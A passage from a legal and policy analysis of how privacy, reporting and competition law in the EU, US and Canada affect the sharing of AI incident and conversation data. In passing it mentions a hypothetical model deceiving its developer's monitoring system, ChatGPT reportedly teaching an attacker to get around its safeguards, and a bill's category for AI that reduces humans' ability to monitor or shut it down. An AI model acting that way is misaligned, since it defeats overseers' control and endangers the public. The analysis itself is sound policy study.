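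The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) lifts the ePrivacy Directive's ban on scanning but expressly provides no lawful basis under the GDPR, so each company must still find one. A company that chooses to scan must use the least intrusive technology, have a person check newly identified material before reporting it, and report every verified suspicion without delay. It must also publish annual figures on its scanning, including error rates, in a standard form that should make companies easier to compare.

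Negotiators have not yet agreed on a permanent law. According to Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), they disagree over whether services may voluntarily scan all users or must scan those under suspicion. Germany's data protection authorities oppose scanning without suspicion (Datenschutzkonferenz, *DSK appelliert an die Gesetzgebungsorgane der Europäischen Union*, 2026). A duty to scan only suspects could intrude on fewer people than permission to scan everyone.

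These events are only a partial guide to AI monitoring, because the scanning rules concern messages between people and probably don't cover conversations with chatbots. The EU had also not imposed a duty to scan, so neither gap tested the effect of one. The events still provide evidence that legal risk can reduce the data companies share, and that some companies will share data despite the risk.

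### A duty to give researchers data

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, provides a test of compulsion. Its Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give approved researchers access to data that the public cannot see. The procedure works as follows:

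1. Researchers apply to a national regulator and describe the data they need.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base checks the application. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The project must help to explain "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health, or assess what the platform does about them.
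3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
5. The platform provides access on terms that suit the sensitivity of the data, for example in a secure computer system from which researchers cannot copy individual records.

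For the platform, an approved request fits the legal obligation basis well, because EU law defines the purpose and a regulator has already considered whether the data are necessary. The researchers need their own lawful basis and must publish their results free of charge.

This procedure is meant to improve on voluntary projects such as Social Science One, through which Facebook promised data to academics in 2018. Facebook released the main dataset almost two years later, after delays over privacy, with statistical noise added to protect users. In 2021 researchers learned that an error had left out about half of Facebook's American users. A legal duty can't prevent errors, but a regulator can set deadlines and decide disputes that academics would otherwise have to settle with the company.

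The application process for non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. The first enforcement results concern a simpler part of Article 40, which requires platforms to let qualifying researchers study data that are already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

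Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding posts that anyone can read, so these cases suggest that platforms had other reasons to resist. Permission to disclose would not have overcome that resistance. The legal duty was not enough by itself either, since the Commission had to investigate and, in X's case, impose a fine.

Article 40 could apply to some AI services. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But a safety regulator could not get the French woman's conversation through the route for researchers, because approved researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks and the measures against them.

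## United States privacy law: user conversations, mandatory reports and searches

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Companies may usually share personal data unless a specific statute or a promise to customers prevents it. The main federal statute on private messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind. Hospitals also follow health-privacy rules, which have their own exceptions for safety reports.

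Suppose the woman whose chatbot told her to stop taking her heart medicine lives in Ohio rather than France. If the Act covers the chatbot, the company can send her conversation to a regulator only under one of the Act's exceptions, even if it has a good reason to share it.

### Contents, records and recipients

Under section 2702 of the federal criminal code, the Act bars two kinds of business that serve the public from knowingly revealing the contents of a user's communications. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, and a "remote computing service" stores or processes data for customers. Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so the ban covers a summary of the woman's conversation as well as a transcript.

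Other records, such as a customer's name or log-in times, get less protection, and the rule depends on who receives them.

| Recipient | Contents of messages | Other records about a user |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher or rival company | Only under an exception | Allowed |
| A US federal, state or local agency | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |

Congress meant to guard against government surveillance, but the ban also complicates safety monitoring. Under this Act alone, a company may give a competitor a list of its users' log-in times, but it needs an exception to give the same list to a safety regulator. Statistics that concern no particular user probably fall outside the ban.

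The exceptions that matter most for AI are:

- **Consent.** The person who wrote a message can agree to its disclosure. An injured user might agree, but someone using a model to plan a crime won't. A court may also reject consent that a company buries in its terms of service.
- **Emergencies.** A company may tell a government agency about messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.
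- **Compelled process.** Investigators can demand contents with a warrant. A subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance, is enough for basic account records.
- **The company's own needs.** A company may make disclosures that are necessary to run its service or protect its rights and property. This might cover sending logs to a contractor who repairs a fault.

None of these exceptions fits a routine safety report to a regulator. The emergency exception could cover a warning before an attack, but not a study of the attack months later. As a check on emergency disclosures, Congress requires the Attorney General to report each year the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received them, according to the text in FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. The count excludes disclosures to local police.

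### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that this law covers conversations with chatbots. The argument builds on how courts treat ordinary websites. For more than 20 years, they have treated the data that pass between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents of communications. A chatbot prompt is much like a search query, and the chatbot's reply also conveys the meaning of the exchange.

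Federal investigators seem to agree. Homeland Security agents cited the Act in their warrant application for a ChatGPT user's data. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. This is weak evidence, as Pfefferkorn acknowledges, because the Homeland Security agent may have reused wording from an email case, and the xAI warrant is sealed. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant or its equivalent before giving police what users wrote. xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

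There are two serious objections to the view that the Stored Communications Act protects chatbot conversations. The first is that the Act's rule for remote computing services protects data only if the company has no permission to look at them for purposes beyond storage and processing, and many chatbot companies use conversations to train models. In July 2024 a California appeals court applied similar reasoning to Snap and Meta, holding that their own use of customers' content took them outside the Act. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argued that the decision upset a decades-old understanding of the Act. The California Supreme Court later agreed to review the decision. The second objection is that a chatbot company may itself be the "intended recipient" of a prompt. The Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure,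 so on this reading the company could give itself permission to disclose the prompt.

Until courts settle these questions, a company can cite the Act as a reason not to share, whether or not the Act applies. Users can sue over unlawful disclosures, and damages start at $1,000 for each successful claimant, which makes sharing a million conversations a large risk.

### Why a state reporting duty may not be enough

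An EU member state can pass a law that gives companies a lawful basis for disclosure under the GDPR, but a US state has less power over the Stored Communications Act. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and section 2702 has no general exception for disclosures that a state requires. If California ordered a company to include a user's messages in an incident report, the order would not by itself lift the federal ban. The premise that privacy laws allow disclosures required by law therefore fails under the Act, at least for duties that states create.

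The conflict should be uncommon in practice, because California's SB 53 requires a short description of an incident, and a company can often describe how a model failed without revealing what any user wrote. However, investigators may be unable to find the cause without the user's words.

The Act also lets a state law authorise an agency to subpoena basic account records, which could show who used a service and when. A company sued over a disclosure can defend itself by showing that it relied in good faith on a "statutory authorization". It might argue that a state reporting law counts, but that argument could fail, and the company could avoid the risk by leaving the messages out of its report. Congress can remove the conflict between reporting duties and the Act, as it has for child sexual abuse material.

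### A duty with its own exception and protection

Federal law combines several rules so that online companies can report child abuse without breaking the Stored Communications Act:

1. **A duty to report.** Under section 2258A, a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual activity.
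2. **A privacy exception.** Section 2702 expressly allows a company to send NCMEC both contents and account records in connection with such a report.
3. **A liability shield.** Section 2258B blocks most lawsuits and criminal charges over reporting, unless the company acted with malice, for example, or recklessly risked physical injury.

A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $1 million. After reporting, a company must preserve the material for a year so that police have time to get a warrant.

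These rules produce many reports. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total.

The 2024 expansion, known as the REPORT Act, is close to a test of whether requiring reports increases them, because companies already reported some suspected child sex trafficking before they had to. According to NCMEC, they filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the duty. General growth in reporting doesn't explain the rise, since the CyberTipline's total fell over the same period, partly because companies began grouping related reports.

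The REPORT Act did more than make trafficking reports mandatory. It brought them under section 2258A, and the privacy exception and the liability shield both refer to reports under that section, so companies gained clearer protection at the same time. NCMEC also published guidance on what to report, and some companies may have relabelled cases they would previously have filed under another heading. The increase is strong evidence for the whole package, but we can't tell from it how much merely permitting reports, with the same protections, would have achieved.

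### Reports from AI companies

The number of reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is misleading because about 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected abuse material in AI training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes these reports as containing "no actionable information". A later version of the page gives a 2025 total of more than 400,000, roughly the number left without Amazon's reports. Of those, more than 182,000 concerned people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. In about 133,000 others, NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was used.

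Companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, so the label is unreliable.

OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, according to TechStory. The increase doesn't measure how much more common abuse became, because ChatGPT also gained users and better detection finds more cases. OpenAI also says it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content.

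The quality of reports is a bigger problem than the quantity. NCMEC named 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI, whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. Section 2258A allows this because it requires a report but leaves most of the details to the company's "sole discretion". NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack information, and in early 2026 it saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services and xAI. An AI incident law that required a report without specifying its contents could have the same weakness.

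### A duty to report, but not to search

Companies can report only what they find, but a law requiring them to scan every conversation for signs of danger could make some of the evidence inadmissible. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons, but if the government compels the search, courts may treat the company as the government's agent. The search may then require a warrant, and a judge can exclude evidence from an unlawful search at trial, so some offenders the law was meant to catch could go free.

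In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court in Denver considered an email that AOL had sent to NCMEC after its software recognised one of the four attachments as known abuse material. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments, including the three that the software had not matched. The court held that NCMEC, although nominally a private charity, was a governmental entity or at least acted as the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search. Ackerman's conviction survived a later appeal because NCMEC had acted in good faith. If Congress set up a private body to receive AI incident reports, that body might also need a warrant to look beyond what a company had already examined.

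To keep companies on the private side of this line, the reporting statute specifies that nothing in section 2258A requires them to monitor users or search for abuse. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), another federal appeals court held that a duty to report what a company finds does not by itself make the company a government agent. The drawback is that a company can reduce its reports by searching less, as Facebook did in Europe.

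A law that only permits private companies to conduct searches can still make those searches the government's. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other cases. The Court treated even the permitted tests as government searches because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and the government wanted the results. It upheld the tests without warrants because they served railway safety rather than ordinary criminal investigation.

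*Skinner* suggests that the purpose of AI monitoring would matter a great deal. A law requiring companies to count how often their models give dangerous medical advice and report only the totals would probably be easier to defend than one requiring them to find potential criminals and send their names to police. Much also depends on whether users can reasonably expect their chats to stay private. A federal appeals court recognised that expectation for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and a commentary in Best Lawyers argues that prompts deserve the same protection.

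### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

Courts can also compel disclosure in private lawsuits. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, but later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

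The judges acknowledged the users' privacy but considered it sufficiently protected because the sample was a small fraction of the logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would strip out identifiers, and a confidentiality order would restrict who could see the conversations. Logs that didn't reproduce any articles were still relevant, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people normally used ChatGPT.

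The order covers about 20 times as many conversations as the WildChat collection, whose donors all consented. OpenAI resisted the order, so permitting disclosure without requiring it would not have produced the same data. But the publishers' lawyers and experts may use the logs only for the lawsuit, and a safety researcher can't ask to see them.

The judges in the case didn't settle whether the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. They decided the publishers' request under the ordinary rules for exchanging evidence, by asking whether the logs were relevant and whether producing them was proportionate. The Act has no exception for civil lawsuits or for messages without names, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* concludes that it probably prevents litigants from using a civil subpoena to get a subscriber's chats from an AI company.

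### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the killings, but did not alert police. Geist (2026) reports in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the company had concluded the activity did not show an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attacker got around the ban by opening a second account.

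OpenAI's threshold resembles the emergency exception in US law, so legal caution could have influenced it. But the reasons the company gave publicly were that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). After ministers threatened regulation, OpenAI wrote that it would refer the same account to police under its revised rules. In that letter, sent about two weeks after the attack, OpenAI dated the revision only to "the past several months", and it did not tell Global News exactly when the change took effect. But OpenAI revised its rules before Canada had introduced any new law, which suggests that company policy mattered more than a legal prohibition.

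The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local body, so its emergency exception doesn't clearly allow a company to send messages directly to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A company could avoid this problem by alerting the FBI.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Other lawsuits allege that the company's global affairs team blocked the alert, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI argues that Canadian courts should hear the families' cases.

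The province also asked for the attacker's chat history. OpenAI refused, and its brief public response to the lawsuit didn't explain why. The Stored Communications Act may offer a reason, since a request from a Canadian province is not a US warrant and the emergency had passed. Days later, the public learned some of what the conversations contained from a journalist, not through a legal process. The conversations indicated that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. That is a product failure as well as a missed warning about a person, and the emergency exception does little to help outsiders investigate it.

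### Canada's proposed law

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require major chatbot services to interrupt conversations in which users express an intention to hurt themselves or others, and to direct those users to human help. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

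As introduced, the bill would require companies to describe any procedures they have for alerting police to serious risks and to disclose how often they use them (McCarthy Tétrault, *Bill C-34*, 2026). It would not create a general duty to call the police, so companies would still make that decision, but outsiders could compare policies that OpenAI and its competitors have largely kept private. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and larger fines for offences.

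British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for greater transparency instead of mandatory police reporting. Over-reporting is a serious concern because of the number of users. If a service with 800 million weekly users flagged one in every 100,000, police would receive 8,000 reports a week, and almost all would probably concern people who were never going to attack anyone.

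The bill also raises a Canadian version of the Fourth Amendment problem. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the constitutional right against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. By 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

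## Competition law: reporting to a regulator and sharing with rivals

Privacy law hardly matters when a developer describes a fault in its model without mentioning users, but competition law may, depending on who receives the description. In the earlier example, the developer whose model deceived the company's monitoring system reports the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, as SB 53 requires. Its engineers also phone two competitors whose models may be doing the same thing. Competition law restricts agreements between companies, so the calls could cause a legal problem that the report does not.

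### When an exchange between competitors breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", without examining their effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements, including most exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason". The Supreme Court set out its three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

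1. The challenger must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the companies must show that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by making a product better.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

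Two timber cases show which exchanges are risky. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers sent their trade association details of their sales, current prices and production plans, and the association urged them not to produce too much. The Supreme Court ruled this illegal. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, it allowed flooring manufacturers to share average costs and past sales, because the figures did not identify customers and the association published them. Courts later added that the same exchange is more dangerous in a market with few sellers, where each can more easily adjust to the others.

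A warning about a jailbreak reveals a weakness in a product, but nothing about prices or output. Usage data can be more sensitive. If three developers told one another which industries' requests were growing fastest, and how much computing capacity each planned to reserve for them, they could quietly avoid competing for the same customers. Sharing only averages reduces the risk, but works poorly in an industry with few firms. Until 2023, US policy on health care generally tolerated price surveys if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of any statistic. Frontier AI developers would struggle to meet the last two conditions.

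Challengers seldom win under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a survey of 897 such cases since 1977, in which challengers lost 809 at the first step. Companies probably face more risk than these figures suggest, because they tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and even a successful defence can take years. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a phone call that a court would probably allow.

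European law reaches similar results through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements, and looser forms of coordination, whose object or effect is to restrict competition. When that is the object, regulators don't have to prove any effect. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five mobile operators had discussed the commissions they paid to dealers, and the Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a breach. The Court presumes that companies act on what they learn from a competitor unless they prove otherwise.

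In the EU, which has no rule of reason as such, Article 101(3) permits an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and not eliminate competition. The companies must prove that the agreement meets all four, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

Technical discussions between engineers can also break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. The companies could clean exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard design for the tank's filler neck. By the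 same logic, two AI developers could tell each other about a fault, but they could not safely agree to do no more about it than regulators require.

### Why a duty to report does not cover the phone call

A company that reports its own incident to a government agency is not making an agreement with a rival, whether or not the law requires the report. As Belfield's view suggested, a reporting duty therefore has no competition-law obstacle to remove. The exception would be if companies decided together what to leave out of their reports.

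SB 53 requires the developer to inform the Office of Emergency Services, but the developer chooses whether to phone competitors, and competition law still applies to those calls. In most cases this makes little difference, because describing the fault does not harm competition. It could matter if the developer forwarded the whole report, and the report included the number of customers affected or the date a repaired model would go on sale.

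There are two ways to spread the warning without an agreement between rivals. The company could publish it, which might help attackers, or the agency could remove the commercial details and send an alert to every developer. The second route makes a reporting duty more useful, because an agency can only pass on what it has received. But it is slower than a direct call between companies, and the agency needs enough technical knowledge to recognise which reports matter to other companies. A private go-between such as the Frontier Model Forum doesn't remove the legal question in the same way, because its members have agreed with one another to supply the information.

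Legislators can also require rivals to share data directly. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, makes companies that register the same substance share the results of tests on vertebrate animals, so that nobody repeats the tests. Newcomers pay part of the cost. Article 25 limits the exchange to technical data and bars companies from discussing their production capacity, sales volumes or market shares. A law requiring AI developers to warn one another about dangerous faults could set the same limits.

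### When another law overrides competition law

Several rules can take cooperation between competitors outside the normal prohibitions, and most of them don't depend on compulsion.

| Rule | When it applies | Must the law require the conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| EU state-compulsion defence | National law leaves companies no choice | Yes |
| Article 101(3) exemption, EU | The agreement meets the four conditions | No |
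| Implied immunity, US | Antitrust law would clearly conflict with a federal system of regulation | No |
| State-action immunity, US | A US state clearly adopts a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the companies | No |
| Express exemption, US | Congress has listed the conduct in a statute | No |

The EU defence comes from *Ladbroke Racing* (1997). Ladbroke, a British bookmaker, had complained about a French system that gave one organisation the exclusive right to take bets on horse races away from the racecourse. The Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are not responsible for conduct if national law requires it or removes any possibility of competing, but they are responsible if the law leaves them room to compete. AI developers therefore have no defence if a government only encourages them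 to exchange information.

Even a legal duty may protect companies only for a time. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the Court held that a competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to break the EU's competition rules. The companies escape penalties for what the law required of them in the past, but they must stop once the authority's decision is final. This defence supports the argument for legal duties better than any other rule in the table, but it covers only what the duty requires. For example, a company that must share the description of a fault cannot use the defence if it also shares its release schedule.

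American law relies less on compulsion. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of agreeing to practices that inflated the price of newly issued technology shares. The Supreme Court blocked the antitrust lawsuit because it was clearly incompatible with securities law. It considered four points:

- The conduct lay squarely within the area that securities law regulates.
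- The Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise it.
- The Commission had used that power.
- Applying both sets of laws risked giving the banks conflicting instructions.

Nobody had required the banks to do what the investors alleged, and the Commission itself disapproved of much of it. The Court worried that juries would confuse illegal collusion with the cooperation needed to issue shares, and that banks would then avoid the lawful cooperation too. AI developers would find it hard to use this precedent because no federal agency supervises their cooperation in nearly as much detail. If Congress ordered developers to warn one another, however, they could not obey both that order and an antitrust ban on the same warning, so a court would very likely let the specific order prevail.

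A state such as California could protect sharing between developers from antitrust law without requiring it. In *Southern Motor Carriers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that trucking companies could jointly propose rates to state regulators because the states' policies permitted it but did not require it. However, the state must clearly intend to displace competition, and its officials must actively supervise the results. A duty to send incident reports to a state office would not protect a phone call between developers, because it neither shows that intent nor puts the call under state supervision.

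Competition law therefore only partly supports the third premise of the argument for legal duties. A European duty to share with rivals would protect companies where a national permission would not, but in the United States, Congress can give the same protection by permitting companies to share.

### Do antitrust fears keep AI companies quiet?

In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce US federal antitrust law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The withdrawal did not change the law, but it removed one source of reassurance for US developers. The guidelines had explained how the agencies judged joint projects and stated that they would not normally challenge a project whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that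 limit, so they mainly lost the general guidance.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case that antitrust fears now block useful cooperation. It reports that developers' employees, off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration. Companies can ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion on a proposed project, but the answer can take months. A 1993 law limits damages for companies that notify the agencies of joint research, but it suits contracts better than quick calls between engineers. The paper's authors belong to the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation.

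Their best evidence concerns distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described large campaigns by Chinese labs to copy American models this way. No single company can see a whole campaign, but companies could recognise more of it by comparing suspicious accounts, the networks behind them, and "hashed" prompts, which are coded so that companies can match identical prompts without revealing the text. But Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that the members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

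This testimony is better evidence of a legal obstacle than a company's silence about its own failures is. Developers want to stop competitors from copying their models, and admitting that someone has tried is hardly embarrassing, so fear of bad publicity can't explain why they stayed quiet. Still, the Forum's members would benefit from an exemption, so Meserole had some reason to emphasise the obstacle.

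Distillation also differs from most incident data because companies might counter it by jointly refusing to serve certain customers, which could amount to a boycott. Discussing a fault in a model carries much less legal risk, and the Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks under their 2025 agreement. Antitrust law seems to hinder joint action more than warnings. The obstacle may be greater for companies outside the Forum, including SpaceXAI and every start-up, because they have neither its established procedures nor large legal departments.

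### The bill to permit sharing

On 23 July 2026 four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced a bill that would create an express exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk:

- A hostile country steals, distils, weaponises or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security. The countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
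- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
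- Outsiders could gain unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of the above or acting for one of the four countries.

The fourth category covers the model that deceived its developer's monitoring system, so the engineers could tell competitors about it. It does not cover the chatbot that told a woman to stop taking her heart medicine, or a hiring tool that rejects people because of their names. Most of the everyday harms that monitoring is meant to reveal would remain under ordinary competition law.

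The protection has conditions. Companies must share information in good faith and only to deal with a covered risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial" amount of other purposes. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses, which might include withholding a warning from its sales staff. The exemption for sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information.

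If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. They have to show only that this is more likely than not, but they may still face a long lawsuit first. The bill would therefore reduce the risk of losing more than the risk of being sued. But it would bind private plaintiffs, whereas agency guidance would describe only the agencies' own intentions.

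The bill also permits companies to agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. Before they begin, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office, refers to notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits, so engineers could exchange a warning without giving notice. The bill does not require companies to wait for approval or for a set period after giving notice, and the notice is kept secret from the public.

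One of the House sponsors, Bob Latta, had offered an earlier version in June as an addition to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has almost the same list of risks, without naming distillation in the category on hostile countries. The larger differences concern enforcement:

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate their strategies | Coordinate and make agreements |
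| Who receives notice of a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| What ends the protection | A finding by either agency that the companies lack good faith or are unreasonably harming competition | Failure to prove good faith and exclusive purpose |
| When the government can stop companies acting in good faith | When either agency finds that they are unreasonably harming competition and a court grants an order | When the Attorney General shows that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall |

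The June version would make abuse easier to stop, but a company could lose its protection because an agency changed its position. Lawyers who already advise companies to stay silent might find that protection too uncertain. The July version gives companies more certainty but doesn't give the FTC a formal role.

Neither version requires anyone to share anything. The sponsors followed the antitrust clause of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which permits companies to exchange information about cyber threats. In the sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a reasonable argument for permitting companies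 to share, since permission would make other motives for silence easier to detect, though it would not overcome them.

The bill also would remove only one obstacle to sharing. It makes no exception to privacy law, so the engineers still could not share a user's messages with a competitor if the Stored Communications Act covers them. And it would not change Article 101, which can apply to American companies whose agreements affect competition in Europe.

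### Objections to an exemption

On 15 September 2026, two Republican senators spoke against antitrust exemptions for safety discussions between AI companies, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). The Trump administration and the FTC's chairman also rejected an exemption that month. In April, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The two positions are compatible if the administration intends to help through guidance, which the agencies can issue without Congress.

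Many antitrust specialists prefer guidance too. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked experts from across the political spectrum how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI. Most opposed a formal exemption, and only a few were open to one. The most common answer was that the agencies should offer guidance instead. Several wanted the agencies to answer companies' questions about specific projects, and one stressed that the answers must be prompt.

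The experts' reasons were that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors, and that a statute is harder to correct than guidance if technology overtakes it. One respondent argued that developers had already shown that they don't act on safety incentives, and that the government should regulate AI in advance by imposing duties on companies rather than exempting them from antitrust law.

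These objections are strongest against coordinated delays. A delay can deprive customers of a better product and give the companies that agreed to it time to catch up with a rival. Such an agreement resembles one to limit output, which courts may condemn automatically. A safety motive may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to discuss prices with clients before the clients chose whom to hire. It argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because companies cannot defend a restriction under the rule of reason by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

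A warning about a fault does not depend on that kind of defence. It leaves each company free to decide how to respond and when to release its model, and safer products count as a benefit under the second step of the rule of reason. Of the remaining risks, internal controls can reduce the chance that the warning includes commercial details, and open membership can reduce the chance that established companies keep useful warnings from newcomers. The Chamber did not ask its experts about sharing incident data, so we can infer little from their opposition to an exemption for slowdowns about whether they would accept one for warnings.

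Congress could enact the bill's protection for sharing without its protection for delays. That would remove the main objection from opponents of slowdowns, though some would still consider any exemption unnecessary. Supporters of coordinated delays would lose the legal protection for them. Just Security argues that if several companies have similar models, one company can't slow distillation by limiting access to its own model, because Chinese labs could copy another company's.

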